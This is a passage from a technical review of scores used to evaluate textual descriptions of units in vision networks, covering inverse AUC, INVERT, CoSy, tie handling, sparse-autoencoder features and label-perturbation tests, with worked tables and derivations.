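Their simulations also compare the inverse AUC with other scores. When 5% of the images showed the concept, the inverse AUC settled faster than recall, precision or IoU. When only 0.1% did, the inverse AUC and precision had much larger errors than recall and IoU. They suggest using another score when concepts are rare. The paper uses "recall" and "precision" in the classifier sense, so the names are swapped here.

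The simulation only weakly supports that advice, because it reports absolute errors, and recall looks more accurate mainly because its true value is close to zero. In the rare case, the true recall and IoU are only 0.018. With 50,000 images, a typical error would be about 0.003 for recall, or 15% of its value, and at most about 0.04 for the inverse AUC, or 5% of its value.

The same study proposes a way to check whether a label is stable. The method draws 100 new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and labels the unit again on each. It then reports the smallest set of labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Yan and colleagues tried this on Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, but not on INVERT. The table shows how often a unit's most common label was assigned.

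| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

Many labels therefore depend on which images are in the dataset. INVERT's narrowest labels may be at least as unstable, since each depends on the ranks of only 50 images. The paper also claims a guaranteed probability that the set contains the right label. Its proof treats the 100 datasets as independent samples, but they all come from the same images, so the sets are better read as a practical check than as a guarantee.

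### Why the search prefers narrow labels

Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT on 50 random units from each of four networks. Without a lower limit on concept frequency, a single ImageNet class typically scored highest. Broader labels scored lower, which the researchers call the simplicity-precision trade-off, where "precision" means a high inverse AUC. A minimum frequency of 0.2% rules out labels that cover only one class, and a minimum of 1% requires a label that covers at least ten classes.

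Unit 88 in the average-pooling layer of the ResNet-18 shows what the limit does. The last two labels come from searches with minimum frequencies of 0.5% and 1%.

| Label | Images | Concept frequency | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 150 | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 350 | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 800 | 1.6% | 0.823 |

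The unit still responds to the trucks that the second label adds, even though that label scores lower. The second label includes all 150 images of the first and 200 others. The two scores imply that these 200 images rank on average above about 89% of the dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance. They lower the score because they activate the unit less than the first 150 do. A concept made of several classes scores roughly the average of those classes, so a search for the highest score will tend to pick the class that scores best.

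The inverse AUC also barely penalises a label for leaving out images that the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds equally to seven classes of truck, and more strongly to all 350 of their images than to any other image. "Truck" then scores 1. "Garbage truck" covers only 50 of these images, but it still scores 0.997 because the other 300 are a small share of the 49,950 images that count as not showing a garbage truck. If the unit fires on exactly the 350 truck images, the IoU is 1 for "truck" and 0.14 for "garbage truck".

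Chance adds to the bias because scores for rare concepts vary more, so the highest of many scores is more likely to belong to a rare concept. If a unit were unrelated to all 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class would still score about 0.63 on average. A category with 5,000 images would almost never score above 0.52 by chance.

The bias matters beyond INVERT, and the inverse AUC is not among the five scores that pass the formal tests of Oikarinen and colleagues for labels that are too narrow or too broad. Setting a minimum concept frequency limits the bias but doesn't remove it, because INVERT has no way to identify the right minimum for a given unit. INVERT avoids the activation threshold of Network Dissection, but the user still has to make a similar choice when setting the minimum frequency. That choice determines whether unit 88 is labelled as a detector of a few kinds of large vehicle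 or of most motor vehicles.

### Inverse AUC and IoU on the same units

In an appendix, Bykov and colleagues compare the labels that maximise the inverse AUC with those that maximise IoU. They study two networks trained on scenes, and draw the labels from the 1,105 concepts in the ADE part of Broden, which has both image labels and masks. The table gives averages over all units in a layer, and each label is a single concept.

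| Layer | INVERT label: inverse AUC | INVERT label: IoU | Network Dissection label: inverse AUC | Network Dissection label: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | 0.883 | 0.001 | 0.555 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet-161, features | 0.893 | 0.002 | 0.745 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet-161, dense block 4 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.688 | 0.015 |

The two scores favour different labels. In layer 4 of the ResNet, INVERT's labels have about a tenth of the IoU of Network Dissection's. The gap in inverse AUC, which favours INVERT's labels, is small in that layer but large in layer 3, where Network Dissection's labels score not far above chance. This is partly because the comparison includes every unit. The average IoU is below 0.04 in all layers but the first, so Network Dissection would not count many of these units as detectors.

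Across the concepts for a single unit, IoU and inverse AUC correlate at only 0.21 to 0.34, even when concepts with an IoU of zero are excluded. They agree in easy cases. For the output units of an object-detection network, the correct labels average an IoU of 0.84 and an inverse AUC of 0.96, while random labels average 0.01 and 0.50.

The bias towards narrow labels is clearer when INVERT can combine concepts into formulas. With two concepts allowed, its average inverse AUC in layer 4 rises from 0.896 to 0.997, but its IoU falls from 0.006 to 0.002. The average inverse AUC also rises above 0.995 in the other three layers. A second concept is unlikely to make nearly every unit almost perfectly explainable. An ADE image has many labels, so joining two labels with AND can select a handful of images, whereas two ImageNet classes never occur together. A formula that matches only the single most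 activating image has an inverse AUC of 1. The search probably finds many such formulas, though the paper does not report how often.

The researchers take two examples as evidence against IoU. Unit 205 in layer 3 gets the label "car" from IoU and "ocean" from inverse AUC. "Ocean" has an IoU of 0, even though ocean scenes are among the unit's most activating images. For unit 269 in layer 4, the concepts with the highest inverse AUC include "throne room" and "apse", which fit the top images better than "nursery" and "attic", the labels from IoU.

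These examples don't settle which score is better, because judging by the top images favours AUC. The activations for unit 205 are averages over the map, and INVERT's AUC uses the same averages, so the top images will tend to fit the labels it chooses. Averaging may also explain how "ocean" can have an IoU of 0. If the sea activates the unit moderately everywhere, the average is high, but possibly no single location reaches the top 0.5% that Network Dissection counts as firing. The disagreement could then come from averaging rather than from the choice between AUC and IoU.

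### Tied activations

The formula that Bykov and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and Yan and colleagues use the same version. It relates to the usual definition as follows:

strict inverse AUC = inverse AUC − ½ × (share of pairs that are tied)

This can change which label wins. Suppose a unit's activation is exactly 0 for 80% of the images. All images of concept A activate it faintly, more than the zeros but less than any other active image. Of the images of concept B, 70% activate it more than anything else and 30% don't activate it at all. If both concepts are rare, the scores are approximately these:

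| | Half credit for ties | No credit for ties |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Concept B | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Half credit gives the unit label B, which covers its strongest responses, while the strict formula gives it label A, which produces only faint responses.

Ties also affect the significance test. Giving tied pairs half credit keeps the expected score of an unrelated concept at 0.5, but for this unit ties reduce the standard error for a 50-image class from 0.041 to about 0.029. Standard Mann–Whitney software and common AUC routines both give half credit, and the Mann–Whitney software also corrects the standard error. Anyone reproducing INVERT should therefore check how their code scores ties before comparing scores with published ones.

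The problem is small for transformer units whose activations are rarely exactly 0, and average pooling limits it in convolutional layers. It is more serious for units that are 0 on most images and have no activation map to average, such as those in AlexNet's fully connected layers.

### Finding a unit for a given concept

We can also use the inverse AUC to find the unit that best detects a given concept. The bias towards narrow labels doesn't arise here, because all candidate units are scored on the same images with the same labels.

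Bykov and colleagues tested units chosen in this way on a different dataset, Caltech101. They took 46 of its classes that have a close match in ImageNet. For each class, they picked the unit with the highest inverse AUC on the matching ImageNet concept. They used these units as a classifier, without training on any Caltech images. Random guessing among the 46 classes would be right about 2% of the time.

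| | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 44% | 63% | 40% | 47% |
| Ten units per class | 31% | 69% | 86% | 79% |
| New output layer trained on Caltech101 | 92% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

To combine several units, the researchers rescaled each unit's activations to between 0 and 1 and took the smallest value, which acts as a graded AND. The same operation can build a detector for a concept that has no label in ImageNet. In a vision transformer, they combined the best units for "boat", "house" and "lakeside", and the combination detected boathouses in the Places365 scene dataset better than any of the three units alone.

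These results are good evidence that a high inverse AUC can carry over to new photographs, but weaker evidence about what each unit responds to. Although the unit with the highest score for "boat" is the best boat detector among the 1,024 candidates in its layer, it may respond just as strongly to something else.

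## Scoring a description with generated images: CoSy

INVERT can choose only from labels that a dataset already has. Other methods write free text, such as "rusty metal surfaces", and no dataset has labels for every such phrase. Researchers who proposed these methods therefore often invented their own tests. MILAN (2022), for example, writes descriptions with an image-captioning model, and its developers measured how closely the wording matched human annotators' descriptions. Two descriptions can agree and both be wrong about the unit, especially as the annotators saw only the images that activated it most strongly.

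Kopf and colleagues generate the missing images instead. Their framework, CoSy (Concept Synthesis), gives the description to a text-to-image model and measures whether the resulting images activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do.

### From a phrase to two scores

The ordinary photographs are called control images, and they usually come from the validation set of the dataset on which the network was trained. Kopf and colleagues generate 50 images for each description, run both sets through the network and compute two scores. The first is the inverse AUC, here the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image. The second compares averages:

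mean activation difference = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) / (standard deviation of activations on control images)

The second score is measured in standard deviations, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten does not change it. In an invented example, five control images activate a unit at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. These activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58. The example also has three descriptions, with three generated images each.

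| Description | Activations on generated images | Inverse AUC | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| "lit desk lamp" | 10, 12, 14 | 1 | 6.3 |
| "bedroom" | 1.5, 1.5, 15 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

"Lamp" and "lit desk lamp" tie on inverse AUC because all their images outrank all the control images, even though the "lit desk lamp" images activate the unit far more strongly. "Lamp" and "bedroom" tie on the mean difference because one bedroom image with an activation of 15 offsets two weak ones. Inverse AUC is not sensitive to such outliers.

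The inverse AUC also differs little between descriptions once they are fairly good. If both sets of activations were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, mean differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations would give inverse AUCs of 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998.

CoSy needs no human raters, but generating the images for three descriptions took about 12 minutes on three graphics processors. At that rate, testing a different description for each of 2,048 units would take almost six days.

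### Checking the image generator

A low score may mean that the description is wrong or that the generator produced the wrong image. To choose a generator and a prompt, Kopf and colleagues took 50 random classes from ImageNet and 50 from Places365. For each class, they used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade to generate 50 images each, and compared these images with natural images of the same class. The table gives the average cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the generated and natural images, where 1 is the maximum.

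| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

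CoSy uses SDXL, with the close-up prompt for networks trained on ImageNet and "photo of" for networks trained on scenes. Apart from the painting prompt, which the paper includes as a poor choice, the options differ by much less than the standard deviation of about 0.08, so the exact wording matters little for class names. It is harder to judge whether 0.72 is good enough, because the paper gives no comparable figure for pairs of natural photographs of the same class.

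The generated images are also rather alike. Two SDXL images of the same ImageNet class have an average similarity of 0.89 with the close-up prompt and 0.84 with "photo of", so the close-up prompt's images are slightly more realistic but less varied. Stable Cascade's images are even more alike, at 0.94. Fifty nearly identical images test a description less thoroughly than fifty varied photographs would.

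This matters most for broad descriptions. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug" and "pug" and for every broader category they belong to, up to "entity". They found no relation between how broad a term was and how similar its images were. The test covers only two chains of categories, but it suggests that a prompt such as "animal" may not produce the variety of animals that the word covers. The score for "animal" would then depend on which animals the generator draws most often.

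Kopf and colleagues also checked whether four networks trained on ImageNet respond differently to generated images, by comparing the activations of 50 output units on generated and natural images of each unit's class. The generated images activated the units slightly more, but the difference was small compared with its spread across classes. The random seed also had little effect. For six classes and ten seeds, the inverse AUC of the correct output unit averaged 0.998 and varied by less than 0.001.

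Both results concern output units, which the network learned to activate for whole objects under many conditions. A unit in an early layer may respond to fine texture or blur, which a generator can get wrong while still drawing a convincing mug. The seed test is also too easy, because scores that close to 1 have little room to vary. A better test would use a description that only partly fits a hidden unit.

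### How the description methods scored

Kopf and colleagues then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's labels, and INVERT could use only one concept per unit. In the table, DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels, and each cell gives the average inverse AUC followed by the average mean activation difference.

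| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
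| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

The choice between CLIP-Dissect and INVERT is less clear than it looks from the table. INVERT selects labels by inverse AUC, which gives it an advantage on the AUC score, as Kopf and colleagues point out. CLIP-Dissect has the higher mean difference on all four convolutional networks. But with only 50 units per network, none of the gaps on those four networks is larger than two standard errors (treating the two sets of scores as independent). The differences are clear only on the two transformers, where INVERT does better on one and CLIP-Dissect on the other.

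MILAN's scores are close to chance, but the reason is uncertain. Its descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that an explanation ought to be understandable, so a phrase nobody can picture is a poor explanation. This is fair for "nothing", but a unit may well respond to white areas, and CoSy could then give a low score to a correct description.

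The same uncertainty affects their comparison of layers. They tested 50 units in each of the four main layers of a ResNet-18 and in its output layer, and added FALCON, a method that matches image captions to a unit's top images and removes concepts that also fit images that activate the unit weakly. FALCON's usual rules accept only 7 units in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4, so the researchers relaxed them to cover 50. Scores generally rose towards the output, more clearly for the mean difference than for the inverse AUC. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still scored well above the other methods, while MILAN and FALCON had inverse AUCs near 0.5.

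Kopf and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle to explain early layers. Their examples from layer 2 support this, since the units seem to detect simple patterns but the methods give them descriptions of complex objects. However, a close-up photograph is an awkward way to depict a simple pattern, so the image generator may be part of the problem.

A different test with generated images did not show a steady rise from early to late layers. In *SAND*, Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) describe units from the image regions that activate them, using a vocabulary of over 190,000 concepts that includes colours and textures. To test a description, they generate images with an older version of Stable Diffusion and ten prompts, then measure the share of images whose activations reach the unit's top 0.1%. The table gives this share for a ResNet-50.

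| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Layer 1 scores higher than layer 3 for all four methods, although no single comparison is decisive because the standard errors are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04. Early layers may therefore be less of a problem when the vocabulary and prompts suit them. The shares are also far above chance, since an unrelated description would put only about 0.1% of its images above the threshold.

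### When control images show the concept

CoSy counts every generated image as showing the concept and every control image as not showing it. The second assumption is often false. If the description is "dog" and the control images come from ImageNet, thousands of them show dogs.

To see how much this matters, let q be the share of control images that show the concept, and suppose the unit responds to them exactly as it does to the generated ones. Comparing a generated dog with a real dog is then a coin toss, so

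measured inverse AUC = (1 − q) × (inverse AUC without such images) + q / 2

The real dogs lower the mean difference by raising both the mean and the standard deviation of the control activations. The table shows how the scores change for a description that would score 1 and 5 if no control image showed the concept. The calculation assumes that activations vary as much among images with the concept as among images without it.

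| Control images with the concept | Measured inverse AUC | Measured mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.1 |

For a single ImageNet class, the false labels have almost no effect. Kopf and colleagues confirmed this for output units by removing the correct class from the control images, which barely changed the scores. For broad concepts, the inverse AUC falls moderately and the mean difference falls a lot. Oikarinen and colleagues describe both scores as unaffected by the missing labels. Their description is more accurate for their own version of the mean difference, which does not divide by the standard deviation and would fall only from 5 to 4.5 in the 10% row.

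Recall and IoU would be much worse choices here. Suppose a perfect lamp unit is tested on 50 generated lamps and 50,000 control images, 200 of which show lamps. The unit fires on all 250 lamps, but only the generated ones have the label, so its recall and IoU are both 0.2. With 500 generated lamps, both scores would rise to 0.71, even though the unit and the description are the same. The inverse AUC is 0.998 in both cases.

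This tolerance creates the same bias towards narrow labels as in INVERT. For example, "red desk lamp" would also score about 0.998 for the lamp unit. INVERT users can limit the bias by setting a minimum concept frequency, but CoSy scores arbitrary phrases, whose frequencies are unknown.

The inverse AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 for ResNet-50 units in the benchmark therefore don't mean that CLIP-Dissect and INVERT explained those units almost completely. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the same two methods had average correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 on a ResNet-50. The two studies used different units and images, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Images of the described concept usually activate the unit, but the description is little help in predicting the unit's activation on most other images.

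### Supplying the missing labels

Oikarinen and colleagues propose, as one remedy, using a second model to judge whether each image, including the control images, shows the concept. Lamps among the control images are then labelled as lamps, and researchers can use correlation or IoU instead of inverse AUC. Labels no longer come from the prompt, so a generated image that failed to show the concept would not be labelled as showing it. However, the result depends on the second model's accuracy and may favour description methods that rely on the same model.

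Another remedy uses the prompt labels only for precision, the share of concept images on which the unit fires. This needs no control labels, because every image in the calculation was generated from the prompt. Human raters can supply recall by judging whether the natural images that activate the unit most strongly fit the description. F1 then combines precision and recall. The figures below for the lamp unit are invented.

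| Description | Recall from raters | Precision from generated images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| "red desk lamp" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| "household object" | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The test uses both precision and recall because precision alone would favour a description that is too narrow, such as "red desk lamp", and recall alone would favour one that is too broad, such as "household object". Raters still need to judge only a few dozen images per unit.

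Srinivas and colleagues already evaluated both precision and recall, though separately. The share of generated images above their threshold is a precision, and their human study approximates recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of language models that combined precision on generated text with recall on existing text, where a model supplied the labels.

The combined score still depends on the firing threshold, which has to be looser for common concepts, as with IoU.

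### Later uses, including sparse autoencoders

*LINE* (2026), which introduces a method for describing vision units with a language model, uses both of CoSy's scores as its benchmark, with control images from ImageNet or Places365. A common benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but developers can also optimise for it. For example, a method that generated images of candidate descriptions and kept the description whose images produced the strongest response would maximise nearly the same quantity that CoSy measures.

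In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) applied the inverse AUC to features of sparse autoencoders as well as to ordinary units. Their method (CSP) represents a unit by the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most strongly, then subtracts what these have in common with similar-looking images that activate it weakly. They tested 200 units from each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP vision transformer. The control set was 500 random photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

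They replaced the mean difference with the average activation on generated images, divided by the unit's highest activation on the probing dataset. This is a sensible change for sparse autoencoders, whose features are 0 on most images. Consider a feature that has the same positive activation on a share q of the control images and is 0 on the rest. Even a perfect description has a mean activation difference of

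√((1 − q) / q)

which is 3 for a feature active on 10% of images, 10 for one active on 1% and 32 for one active on 0.1%. An average over many features would mostly reflect the rarest ones. Dividing by the maximum gives 1 in all three cases, although the result then depends on a single image.

Bouanani and colleagues also computed the correlation between activations and SigLIP's scores on natural images. The table gives averages over the four networks, with ImageNet-21k class names as the possible labels.

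| Method | Activation on generated images (share of maximum) | Inverse AUC | Correlation on natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

CSP ranks first on the activation score and Linear Explanations ranks first on the correlation, while the inverse AUC does not separate them. Bouanani and colleagues attribute the difference in rankings to the fact that Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, whereas CSP is better at finding labels that activate a unit strongly. SigLIP may also give Linear Explanations an advantage, as it did in the human study with a SigLIP prior.

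The type of autoencoder affected the results more than the description method did. Generated images reached 50% to 57% of the maximum activation for an autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per input. They reached 29% to 35% for one with an ordinary sparsity penalty, about the same as for the ResNet units. Sparse autoencoder features are therefore not always easier to describe than single neurons, at least by this measure.

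Generated images can help separate concepts that usually appear together in a dataset. For example, nearly all the images that activate one feature most strongly contain both a spider and a web. Other methods labelled this feature "spider" or "garden spider", but generated images of spiders did not activate it strongly, while images generated from CSP's label, "spider web", did. This test can work even if the dataset has few webs without spiders, as long as the generator does not add a web to every spider image.

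Narrow labels may explain part of CSP's lead. For a unit that responds to palms at resorts, its label was "thatch palm", whereas the label from Linear Explanations was "palm". A score based on generated images does not test whether the unit also responds to other palms. When Bouanani and colleagues added labels from a model that had seen both strongly and weakly activating images, CSP's inverse AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.90. Its correlation also rose, from 0.242 to 0.257, so the new labels were probably somewhat better and not just narrower.

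The approach also needs a generator that can produce images of the subject. Bouanani and colleagues had none for skin lesions, so in their study of a melanoma model they could use only the correlation, computed with labels from a dermatology model. CSP had a lower correlation than CLIP-Dissect when both chose from the eight diagnostic classes (0.12 against 0.21).

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) evaluates sparse-autoencoder features with an automated version of the two-image task instead of CoSy's scores. GPT-5.6 Terra receives an explanation, as text or example images, and predicts which of two images activates the feature more. This can test a description without generating images from it. The benchmark uses 1,000 features and 5,000 image pairs for each combination of dataset and network. The researchers first removed features that were active too often or almost never, and those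 that responded more to backgrounds, so the results do not apply to an autoencoder's features as a whole.

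## Testing the scores by adding and removing labels

Network Dissection, INVERT and CoSy can score different labels highest for the same unit, and it is hard to tell which score is right when nobody knows what the unit responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a label they know or assume to be correct. They make the label worse in a controlled way and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the score can't distinguish a correct label from a much worse one. The idea comes from a 2018 study that ran similar checks on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that a network's decision depends on.

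### Halving and doubling a correct label

The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test imitates a description that is too broad. It keeps every existing label and adds new ones to random images that don't show the concept:

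chance of adding a label = (images with the concept) / (images without it)

On average this doubles the number of labels. If 50 of 50,000 images show flamingos, about 50 of the other 49,950 become false flamingos.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real mistakes are of one of these two kinds. For example, the label "train" is too narrow for a unit that responds to both trains and invertebrates, and "bird" is too broad for one that responds only to birds in flight.

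They rescale every score so that its possible values range from 0 to 1. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. This must hold for real units and for simulated ideal units, which fire on exactly the images that show their concept.

The real units come from eight settings, six with images and two with text. In five of them, training fixed the correct concept for each unit. These five cover the output units of two image classifiers, the output units of two versions of the language model GPT-2, and the units of a concept bottleneck model, which has a layer trained to predict listed concepts. A sixth setting uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of unit activations, trained to detect a concept. The other two use hidden units, whose correct concepts are unknown, so the researchers use the concept with the highest IoU when the unit is counted as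 firing on its top 0.5% of images.

That choice gives IoU an advantage. Extra labels raise IoU only if the ratio of firing to non-firing images among them exceeds the current IoU, as when a concept is added to a formula with OR. For random labels and a unit that fires on 0.5% of images, that ratio is on average at most about 0.005. A label chosen for its high IoU will nearly always have an IoU above that, so IoU was almost certain to pass the extra-labels test on hidden units. It also passes that test on the output units, where the labels were not chosen by IoU.

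### Which scores fell

The table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit's firing and the label agree. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without first subtracting each list's mean.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails extra labels |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails extra labels |
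| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails missing labels |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails missing labels |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |

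Only these five of the 18 scores pass both tests. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels test, as does the inverse AUC that INVERT uses to choose labels. The recall that human raters estimate from the images that activate a neuron most strongly fails the other test completely.

A share near 50% is no better than chance. Deleting labels at random removes firing and non-firing images in the same proportion, so precision stays the same on average. But most of the results use only one random deletion per unit, which moves precision slightly up or down, so precision falls for about half the units.

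The averages for the two AUCs also hide large differences between settings. The table shows each of them in the test that it fails.

| Units | AUC, extra labels | Inverse AUC, missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, outputs (ImageNet) | 30% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, hidden units (ImageNet) | 49% | 47% |
| ResNet-18, outputs (Places365) | 59% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, hidden units (Places365) | 51% | 50% |
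| Concept bottleneck model (birds) | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probes on CLIP (birds) | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, outputs | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-2 XL, outputs | 49% | 29% |

Both scores would pass on the two bird settings. The researchers kept only bird features, such as wing colour, that appear in at least 5% of the photographs, while a single ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of images. Without the bird settings, the averages would be 47% for the AUC and 37% for the inverse AUC.

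IoU passes the missing-labels test only on average, falling for just 57% of the ResNet-18's output units. An overly strict firing threshold is a likely cause. Suppose 100 images show a concept and the unit fires on 10 of them and no others, for an IoU of 0.10. Deleting half the labels keeps those on about 5 of the 10 images the unit fires on and 45 of the other 90, for an expected IoU of about 5/55, or 0.09. This fall is so small that chance reverses it in over a third of such deletions. When a unit fires on far fewer images than show the concept, IoU behaves almost like precision and has the same weakness.

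The way researchers sample images can also make a good score fail the test. Studies of language models often compute correlation on a mix of the strongest inputs and random ones, to reduce labelling. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. If a concept has a frequency of 0.1%, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs receives a false label is about 2.5%, so the sample usually contains no false labels. In the simulation at that frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of runs. *Beyond Top Activations* reweights the sample to undo the bias, which removes the problem in principle.

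### A unit that matches its concept perfectly

The ideal unit shows where the failures come from. Suppose it fires on exactly the images with its concept, which make up a share g of the dataset, so every score starts at 1. With yes-or-no labels, the AUC is

AUC = ½ × (1 + recall − C / (C + D))

where C counts the images with the concept on which the unit is silent, and D those with neither.

Deleting half the labels lowers recall to ½ and leaves C at 0, so the AUC falls by 0.25 to 0.75, whatever the frequency. Doubling the labels leaves recall at 1. The false labels cover a share g of all images, and they all fall within the share 1 − g where the unit is inactive. C / (C + D) is therefore g / (1 − g), and the AUC falls by half of that.

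When the activations are also just 0 or 1, the inverse AUC has the same form with the roles exchanged:

inverse AUC = ½ × (1 + precision − B / (B + D))

Here B is the number of images where the unit fires without the concept. Doubling the labels halves precision and lowers the score by 0.25. Deleting half the labels leaves precision at 1 but adds a fraction g/2 of all images to B. Images without a label now make up 1 − g/2 of the total, so the score falls by half of (g/2) / (1 − g/2), or g / (2(2 − g)).

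| Score | Loss from missing labels | g = 0.1 | g = 0.001 | Loss from extra labels | g = 0.1 | g = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | g / (2(1 − g)) | 0.056 | 0.0005 |
| Inverse AUC | g / (2(2 − g)) | 0.026 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the example with six animals, the unit fires on half the images. Changing the label from "pet" to "animal" doubles the number of labelled images and lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.5. If the unit fired on 0.1% of the images, doubling the labels would lower the AUC by only 0.0005, even though half of the labels would be wrong.

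This happens because the AUC compares the false labels with all the images on which the unit is silent. In the example of 50 flamingos among 50,000 images, there are as many false labels as true ones, but the false ones are spread over 49,950 silent images. Only 0.1% of those images have one, so nearly every pair of one firing and one silent image is still in the right order. Deletions have little effect on the inverse AUC for the same reason, because the 25 flamingo images that lose their labels are added to 49,950 other unlabelled images. IoU excludes images that have neither firing nor label, so adding more of them can't reduce the effect of a mistake on the score.

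Oikarinen and colleagues report simulated AUC losses in the extra-labels test that are about one and a half times what their own definition gives. At g = 0.1, they report a loss of 0.084 instead of 0.056. At g = 0.499, they report a loss of 0.756, which is impossible under that definition. Every firing image still has its label, so each pair is at worst a tie, the AUC can't go below 0.5, and the loss can't exceed 0.5. Their figures for balanced accuracy, which equals the AUC when labels are yes or no, match the formula.

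Real units show a similar discrepancy. The paper uses the same threshold for every score on the hidden units of the ResNet-50, so AUC and balanced accuracy should agree closely. In the extra-labels test, however, AUC fell for 49% of these units and balanced accuracy for 21%. The published AUC shares therefore probably differ somewhat from what the definition would give. The conclusion still holds, because balanced accuracy fails the same test, with 98.7% for missing labels and 53.7% for extra labels over all settings. The simulated loss also shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer, with or without the error.

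### How many wrong labels one firing image is worth

On an ideal unit, the AUC still ranks the correct label first, but only by 0.0005. On an imperfect unit, it can rank the broader label higher. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has 50 of flamingos and 250 of other wading birds, and a unit fires on just 50 images, of which 45 show flamingos and 5 show other wading birds.

| Label | AUC | Inverse AUC | IoU | Correlation |
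|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flamingo" | 0.950 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| "wading bird" | 0.997 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

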